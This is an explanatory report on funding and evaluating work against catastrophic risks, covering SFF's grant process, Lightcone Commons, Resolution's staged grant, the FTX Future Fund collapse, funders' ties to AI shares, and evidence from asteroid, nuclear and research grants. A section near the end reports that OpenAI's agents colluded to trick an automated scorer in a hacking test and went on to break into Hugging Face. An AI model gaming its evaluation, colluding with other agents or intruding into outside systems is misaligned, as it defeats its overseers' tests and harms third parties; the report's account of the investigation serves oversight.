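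5. Tallinn estimated the value of giving each recommender another dollar to allocate.
6. The software combined all the estimates into a set of grants, and Tallinn made final adjustments.

Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for project A at 10 points a dollar and the next $100,000 at 4. They value the first $200,000 for project B at 6 points a dollar and anything beyond that at 2. With a budget of $300,000, A gets $100,000 and B gets $200,000. With $400,000, the extra $100,000 goes to A.

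A project can do well with only a few strong supporters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, might have lost an ordinary vote, but it received a recommendation of $1.6 million. Nearly all of that came from the three recommenders on the "freedom" track, one of two specialised panels that worked alongside the main one.

The results depend heavily on whom the funder trusts, and a different panel or funder could have chosen a very different list from the same applications. The three recommenders on the "freedom" track allocated $14 million, although SFF had expected $2 million to $4 million. The three on the "fairness" track allocated $1.8 million.

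The recommenders proposed only $30,000 for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, whose supporters calculate that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AI safety research. SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, got $1.5 million. The recommenders may have doubted the calculations about food, or thought the Alliance could raise money elsewhere.

Speculation grants make up for the slowness of a large round. Some applicants had already received more than the recommenders eventually thought they should get. The excess came to $590,000, about 9% of the money SFF had paid out by then, which seems a modest price for faster funding.

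Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Their track contributed only $46,000 to MIRI's grant, as expected if they had recused themselves. Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the software, received a recommendation of $1.3 million.

### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure opened a version of this system, Lightcone Commons, to other funders, who can rank projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust. Its head, Oliver Habryka, wants to fix the problem that donors have a reason to wait, since someone else may pay first. Investors do not have this problem because they gain by backing a good company early.

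Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in that round. If one is giving away $6 million and another $3 million, they pay $200,000 and $100,000 of a $300,000 grant. If the larger giver wants the project to receive no more than $240,000, they split that amount into $160,000 and $80,000, and the smaller giver also pays the remaining $60,000.

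The rule is simple, and the software can recalculate every share when a donor changes their mind. But donors still have a reason to wait, because if the smaller donor hides its interest in the project, the larger one may pay the whole $300,000. The split also ignores wealth, so a billionaire who brings $3 million to a round pays the same share as a much poorer donor who brings the same amount.

Funders pay a 3% fee to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they follow. An evaluator who directs $3 million therefore earns $60,000, whether or not the grants achieve anything. Nobody can veto another funder's grant. This protects unpopular ideas, but it also lets a single funder support a project that most evaluators consider harmful.

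In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the platform an urgently needed idea. His opinion is informed but not disinterested, since he has taken part in SFF's process four times and was to be an evaluator in the first round.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons has since decided which grants to make. In July, Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million. The provisional list of contributions included $10 million from Tallinn, about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors, and about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and another pooled fund.

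Tallinn's contribution was conditional on $10 million from others, who had provisionally offered about $14.3 million. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the remaining offers would have fallen just short of $10 million, and the round could have lost $15 million of its $24.3 million. Conditions like Tallinn's encourage others to give, but they can also cause a round to lose the conditional contribution when another donor withdraws.

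### A grant in two stages

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, a group that works on AI alignment, is nearly five times the total SFF recommended in 2025. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the group gets $108 million unconditionally and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

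Splitting a grant this way limits what the funder loses if a plan goes badly. Suppose Resolution has a 60% chance of meeting the conditions in full, and otherwise gets none of the second part. On average, Coefficient would then pay $139 million and keep $21 million for other projects. Resolution can still offer people jobs without waiting for the second decision.

The conditions on hiring and computing needs show whether Resolution can use more money, but not whether its research makes AI safer. A condition based on research results would test that more directly, but it might push researchers towards topics where they expect to succeed. It would also fit badly with one of Resolution's aims, finding out why alignment may be hard, because a discouraging result could be among its most useful.

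Funders can also make the first stage much smaller. The Laude Institute, which receives money from the US National Science Foundation, gives eight teams $250,000 each and lets them compete for $10 million after six months. It spends $2 million to learn about the teams before committing the larger sum. Bak-Coleman objects that this runs science like a start-up programme and favours topics that suit industry. A small first stage would also have been a poor fit for Resolution, because it has to persuade researchers to turn down well-paid jobs at AI companies.

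### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Resolution's grant is about as large as the total the FTX Future Fund promised in 2022. That fund opened in February of that year with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It aimed to spend at least $100 million within the year and used most of the methods described above, including an open call, regranting and prizes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

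Grantees who had hired people or signed leases because they expected promised grants had to find the money elsewhere. Those who had already received their money risked losing it, because Bankman-Fried had misused customers' deposits and the bankrupt company could try to recover what it had given away. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $27 million. Groups that had never dealt with FTX also found it harder to get grants, because Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar when many more applicants needed help.

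Critics blame effective altruist leaders for tying so much work and so much of their reputation to one man. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of these leaders had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier. In their defence, professional investors with far more access to FTX's accounts had missed the fraud too. The fund's methods had little to do with its failure, and other funders still use them.

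Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. SFF now offers part of its money as matching pledges, to push grantees to seek other donors. But Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, although Resolution hopes to find others.

### Does AI safety depend on AI share prices?

Having several donors protects a charity less if they all own the same shares. Suppose a charity has five donors, each with a 10% chance of stopping next year. If the donors stop independently of one another, the chance that all five stop is 1 in 100,000. If all five stop whenever AI shares crash, and only then, the chance is 10%.

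Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI.

Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. A donor with 80% of its wealth in these companies' shares would lose 64% of its wealth in such a fall, or 32% if it had sold half the shares beforehand.

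Another commenter replied that money for AI safety might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly. The same reasoning supports safety funders keeping their shares. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares will probably rise, and the funders will have more to spend when the danger is greatest. But shares can also crash for reasons that don't reduce the danger, such as a government closing one company in favour of another. The argument also doesn't apply to work on pandemics or nuclear war, which often relies on the same donors and would be just as necessary after a crash.

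A steady share price would not remove the conflict of interest. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. A group that depends on donations from Anthropic's shareholders may hesitate to call for a halt to Anthropic's work. People may also suspect it of treating Anthropic's rivals more harshly, which makes even a sound investigation of OpenAI easier to dismiss.

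Defenders can point out that people who worried about AI early were the most likely to invest in a company that promised to be careful, and that few others were willing to pay for safety research. Some donors have tried to separate their giving from their gains. Pollard reports that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit personally. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some future gains will go to malaria nets. These steps address private profit, but a rise in AI shares could still increase the donors' charitable budgets.

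Founders Pledge treats its independence from the largest funders as an advantage, and for some work it clearly is. An organisation that audits AI companies could ask its donors what they own and publish the answers. When deciding how large a reserve to keep, it could count donors who depend on the same company as a single donor.

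## Checking whether a programme worked

A funder that pays to prevent a rare catastrophe will probably see no catastrophe, whether or not the money did any good. It therefore learns little from the outcome, unlike a charity that hands out malaria nets and can count malaria cases afterwards.

### What quiet years prove

Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a programme may have halved that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is

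*0.99^10 ≈ 90%* if the programme did nothing

*0.995^10 ≈ 95%* if it halved the risk

Someone who began by thinking these two cases equally likely should, after ten years without a catastrophe, put the chance that the programme worked at 95/(95 + 90), or about 51%. Raising that to 95% would take about 550 years without a catastrophe. For the toy programme, which cuts a risk of 1% a decade to 0.99%, it would take about 290,000 years, almost as long as our species has existed.

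A catastrophe would give the evaluator more evidence, but it would not settle the question either. If one happened during the decade, the chance that the programme had worked would fall from 50% to about 34%. A programme that halves the risk still leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe per decade, so some effective programmes will appear to have failed.

Evaluators can learn faster from events that happen more often than the catastrophe itself. If a review of nuclear warning systems cut serious false alarms from four a year to two, there would be about ten alarms over five years instead of 20. If the rate had stayed at four a year, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be about 1%. But the count does not measure how likely each alarm was to start a war. It could also rise as safety improves, if officers begin to report alarms they used to keep quiet about.

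### Six kinds of evidence

For most programmes, evaluators have to rely on evidence other than whether the catastrophe happens. The table ranks the usual substitutes roughly by strength, starting with those that depend least on judgement.

| Evidence | Example | What evaluators must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the hazard | Share of large asteroids with known orbits | Whether anyone would deflect one in time |
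| Test of the countermeasure | Crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid | Whether it would work on a different asteroid |
| Exercise | Officials rehearse a pandemic | Whether they would act the same way in a real one |
| Adoption of a policy | A law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders | Whether suppliers comply and attackers find another route |
| Research outputs | Papers on AI alignment | Whether anyone uses the results, and whether they work |
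| Expert review of counterfactual impact | Specialists judge what a grant changed | Nearly everything |

Expert review ranks lowest because it is mostly opinion, but evaluators can rarely do without it. A measured fall in a hazard does not show who caused it, so someone has to judge what would have happened without the funding.

An exercise can reveal a weakness that nobody then fixes. In 2019 American officials rehearsed their response to an imagined influenza pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. They found shortages of equipment and confusion about which agency was in charge. COVID-19 exposed the same problems a year later.

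A government can also adopt a policy and ignore it. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. An evaluator who counted ratifications would have recorded a success even though the danger had grown.

Expert ratings have a mixed record too. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for pandemic preparedness, and both then suffered more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked below them. Defenders of the index say it measured what countries were able to do and could not predict whether their leaders would do it. That is a fair defence, but a funder who wants to prevent deaths needs to know both what a country can do and whether its leaders will do it.

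### Asteroids

Asteroid defence has the best evidence of any protective programme. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and an estimated 50 still to find, so astronomers have found about 95% of them. They have found about 45% of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres, with 11,373 known and about 14,000 still to find.

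Astronomers estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered partly from how often they detect ones already in the catalogue. If a telescope picks up 100 large asteroids and 95 are already listed, the catalogue is roughly 95% complete. This method overestimates completeness if the undiscovered asteroids follow orbits that telescopes rarely see, so astronomers correct for this. The total is still an estimate, so the percentage found can change without any new discoveries. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that about 40% of roughly 25,000 140-metre asteroids had been found, The Washington Times reported. That would be about 10,000, fewer than NASA had already listed six months earlier, so the lower percentage does not mean that the number of known asteroids fell.

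Each discovery lowers the estimated risk by a small, calculable amount. Newberry started from a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact per century. Split equally among some 924 large asteroids, that is about 1 in 4.6 million each. Astronomers can subtract an asteroid's share once they calculate its orbit and find that it will miss. Once they have cleared 874, the remaining risk is about 1 in 92,000.

The telescopes did not prevent all of the difference, because those asteroids were never going to hit Earth this century and finding them did not change their orbits. The search could save lives only if it found an asteroid on a collision course and people then deflected it or prepared for the impact. If early warning has a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the deaths, as Newberry assumes, a search that removed 95% of the *estimated* risk protected against only about 5% of the original danger.

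Astronomers rate individual asteroids on the Palermo scale:

*rating = log₁₀(chance of this impact ÷ chance of a random impact at least as large before then)*

The European Space Agency's *Newsletter July 2026* describes a newly found asteroid, 2026 MT1, that has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of hitting Earth in 2052 or 2102. Its rating of −3.5 means the danger is about 1/3,000 of the background risk, but that still put it in the top ten on the agency's list. The estimated chance of impact often rises before it falls to zero, because new observations rule out some of an asteroid's possible paths while those that hit Earth remain. Evaluators should not mistake that rise for a failure of the programme.

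### Checking the forecasts about asteroids

In 2003 a NASA study team compared the costs and benefits of searching for smaller asteroids. It estimated that a suitable survey would cost $236 million to $397 million, and that the benefits would greatly exceed the cost. The 140-metre target comes from that study and was chosen because finding 90% of the asteroids above that size would remove most of the remaining risk from those less than a kilometre across.

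The 2003 study's cost estimate was far too low. The NEO Surveyor telescope alone will cost $1.6 billion, more than twice the study's upper estimate even after adjusting for inflation, and the search is less than half finished. The survey's benefits could still exceed this higher cost, but an evaluator who cites the study as proof of good value should redo the calculation with the updated cost.

The deflection test had a clearer result. Before its DART spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos, NASA defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds in the asteroid's orbital period. The measured change was about 32 minutes, or about 26 times that minimum. Debris thrown off the surface acted like rocket exhaust and added to the push.

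The threshold was low because NASA based it on what telescopes on Earth could measure reliably, and producing a measurable change is much easier than protecting a city. DART changed the asteroid's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. The same push, given to an asteroid of that size ten years before impact, would shift it by roughly 2,500 kilometres, less than half of Earth's radius. Deflecting an asteroid heading for the middle of the planet would take several such spacecraft or a much longer warning.

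NEO Surveyor is still in assembly and testing, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape*, and will not finish its first survey until the early 2030s. To judge what the telescope adds, an evaluator needs to know how the search would have gone without it. Existing telescopes find around 500 of these asteroids a year. At that rate, they would take about 23 years to find the roughly 11,500 still needed for the 90% goal. But the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will find many of the same asteroids, so the evaluator should credit NEO Surveyor only with those that other telescopes would have missed or found much later.

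### The MacArthur Foundation's nuclear grants

Nobody can directly observe the risk of nuclear war. By June 2020 the MacArthur Foundation had spent $100.8 million on 228 grants to 88 organisations through its Nuclear Challenges programme. The foundation wanted a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and, by 2030, an international agreement to stop making weapons-usable material and eliminate existing stocks. It hired the consultancy ORS Impact to check its progress.

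ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) draws on interviews, surveys, grant reports and an analysis of Congress. The evidence becomes weaker as the goals become more ambitious:

| Aim | Finding |
|---|---|
| Research and dialogue | Many credible proposals, and talks between rival countries that stayed open |
| Decisions by individual countries | Grantees contributed to four, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina |
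| Stable treaties and norms by 2025 | Considerably weaker than when the programme began |
| Agreement on weapons material by 2030 | Negotiations stalled, with no clear way forward |

Two of the four measures of stability, the number of nuclear-armed countries and the number of weapons, had not got worse, but ORS Impact found it hard to connect either to the grants. It classed much of the progress as "palliative", meaning that the grantees had slowed a decline. This kind of success is especially hard to verify, because the evaluator has to compare a bad outcome with a worse one that never happened.

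The evaluation offers several possible reasons for the limited progress. The political climate may have been too hostile, the data may have been too poor to show the connection, or the foundation's theory of how grants would lead to treaties may have been wrong. A funder would wait in the first case, measure better in the second and change its strategy in the third, but the evaluation could not establish which explanation was right.

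MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* recounts that the foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field. It spent another $30 million over three years to help grantees through the transition. The evaluation was only one influence on the decision, and the foundation had also recently changed presidents. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* explains that the programme had a time limit and a midpoint review from the start, which gave the foundation a natural moment to stop.

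The foundation warned in its summary of the evaluation that applying the findings more broadly would be "a misuse of this report". Some donors have still treated the withdrawal as evidence that nuclear philanthropy does not work. The evaluators asked whether one strategy would reach two very ambitious goals on time, not whether the money was well spent. If a funder will pay $100 million for each basis point of risk reduction, the programme needed to lower the risk by only about one basis point to justify its cost. No measure in the evaluation could have detected such a small change in either direction.

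### Reviewing small research grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere searched for public information on what had become of the fund's grants that were at least two years old, and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
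| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

If every grant in the "very little information" row failed, 48% of the grants met expectations. If they all succeeded, 74% did. The range is wider when measured in money, from 41% to 76%. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. He first took the lack of public information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

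One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 views a video, and Sempere put the cost at around seven cents a view. That is cheap, and such a review can measure it, but nobody knows how many viewers became researchers or donors, or whether those who did made AI safer.

Sempere at first found the overall success rate disappointing, then noted that it might be right for a fund that takes risks. If nine out of ten grants of equal size achieve nothing and the tenth does 20 times as much good as an ordinary grant, the ten together still do twice as much good as ten ordinary grants. A success rate is therefore of little use without an estimate of how much the successes achieved, which a brief internet search cannot provide.

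### Reviewing the grantmakers

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities, reviews the organisations that choose grants on donors' behalf. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) examined the Emerging Challenges Fund run by Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that advises large donors. The review took about ten researcher-days, including planning and discussion.

Townsend saw private documents for some of the grants and was impressed by how carefully Longview consulted experts and considered the case against each one. Longview's forecasts for one older grant could be compared with public information, and the recipient had done at least as well as Longview expected. But forecasts were optional at Longview, and its staff checked them only when considering a renewal.

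The review mostly assessed how Longview made decisions, because there was little evidence about the results of those decisions. A careful process makes good grants more likely, but a funder could follow one for years while relying on a mistaken theory of what reduces risk. Townsend found no justifiable reason to prefer either Longview's fund or the Long-Term Future Fund for a donor's next dollar. Giving What We Can decided to split its money equally between the two funds.

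Giving What We Can had helped create the Longview fund, had written its public reports, and belonged to the same legal entity. Townsend disclosed these ties, and Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications during the evaluation. This makes the review easier to trust, although readers still cannot check the confidential grants behind its conclusions.

### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

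After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its offices for a total of six days. Two came from the evaluation group METR and the third from Redwood Research, which relies heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers the agents' activity from 26 June to 13 July.

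The agents had been taking a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that many of their messages to one another were about how to trick the automated scorer. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have developed from attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

This finding is useful because it shows developers what to fix. Whether it has lowered the risk of a catastrophe depends on what they changed in response. Nearly three weeks before the report came out, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) described OpenAI as already monitoring its agents more closely and slowing its research to improve security. An evaluator who credited the investigation with every later improvement would wrongly include some that OpenAI had already begun.

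A better evaluation would identify what OpenAI learned from the investigators and what it changed as a result. Safeguards for AI are easier to test than those against nuclear war in one respect, because a developer can repeat a test thousands of times. OpenAI could run the same tasks with and without a new safeguard and count how often the agents conspire. The results might not apply to a more capable model, or to one that recognises the test, but they would be much stronger evidence than the existence of a report.

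### Warning signs

The most common error is to count activity as impact. For example, astronomers knew of about 1,000 near-Earth asteroids at the start of the century and more than 40,000 by November 2025, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *We've now found 40,000 asteroids that could pose a threat to Earth*. Most are too small to threaten more than a town, and the total could double without bringing the search for the larger ones much closer to completion. A better measure is the share of asteroids above a given size that astronomers have found.

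Claims also tend to grow as people retell them. ORS Impact found progress towards the MacArthur programme's short-term aims, but only weak evidence that this would lead to anything larger. *Nuclear Challenges*, a later account on the MacArthur Foundation's website, says that the evaluation found "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". It says in the same paragraph that the programme was not on course to reach its main goals, but a reader who remembers only the first claim will think that somebody measured a fall in the risk.

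A programme's goals can also change. Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of the 140-metre asteroids by 2020, but NEO Surveyor's first target is to find two-thirds within five years of starting work. That target is reasonable for a telescope that waited so long for funding. If the telescope meets it in 2033, an evaluator should report both that NEO Surveyor succeeded and that the national search was still incomplete 13 years past its deadline.

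Evaluators have reason to be lenient with an organisation they depend on for money or access, though the MacArthur case shows that a paid evaluator can still deliver bad news. SC Magazine UK reports that OpenAI did not pay the investigators of the Hugging Face breach but gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models. OpenAI could also remove information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. A funder can reduce the pressure to be lenient by paying for the review separately and agreeing in advance that the evaluator may publish the result.

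### A monitoring plan

Most of these problems are easier to prevent before the grant is paid. Suppose a funder is considering giving $3 million over three years to a nonprofit that plans to persuade DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Test orders show that 24 of the 40 suppliers ship dangerous fragments without asking questions. The nonprofit divides the suppliers at random into two groups of 20, with 12 careless suppliers in each, and approaches one group a year before the other.

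| Date | Milestone | Forecast before funding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Test orders placed with all 40 suppliers | 95% | No second payment until this is done |
| 18 months | Careless suppliers in the first group fall from 12 to 8 or fewer | 60% | Funding stops if 11 or more remain |
| 36 months | Careless suppliers in both groups fall from 24 to 10 or fewer | 35% | Outside review before any renewal |

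The second group shows what would have happened without the programme. Suppose the number of careless suppliers falls from 12 to 6 in the first group, and from 12 to 10 in the second before anyone approaches it. The programme then accounts for about four of the six improvements in the first group. With only 20 suppliers in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the funder should check whether the second group improves once it joins the programme.

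The funder should also write down how much it expects the risk of a catastrophe to fall if the programme reaches its final milestone. Nobody can check that number, but others can dispute it, and the funder cannot quietly raise it later to justify a renewal.

A funder can learn much more about its judgement from fifty forecasts than from one. If staff gave each of 50 milestones a 70% chance and only 25 happened, the staff were almost certainly overconfident, because luck alone would produce so poor a result less than 1% of the time. The funder can then lower its estimates for the next round.

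A stopping rule is useful because staff who have spent years on a programme will usually find a reason to continue. The rule should still allow written exceptions, since a milestone can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the programme's value, such as an election. If the funder stops, a final grant like MacArthur's gives organisations time to find other money.

Publishing failures is the hardest part of evaluation. Sempere kept most of his assessments private because a bad review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of his judgements might be wrong. But selective publication misleads readers. Suppose 40 of 100 grants succeed, and the public record covers all 40 but only 15 of the 60 failures. Readers will see a success rate of 73% instead of 40%. A funder can avoid this, without naming anyone, by publishing totals that cover every grant, including those it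 could find nothing about.

Small grants do not justify much evaluation, since a thorough study could cost more than a $37,000 grant. A fund that makes hundreds of small grants could pick 20 at random each year and ask an outsider to examine them closely. The sample has to be random because a fund that chooses the cases itself will tend to choose the ones it is proud of.
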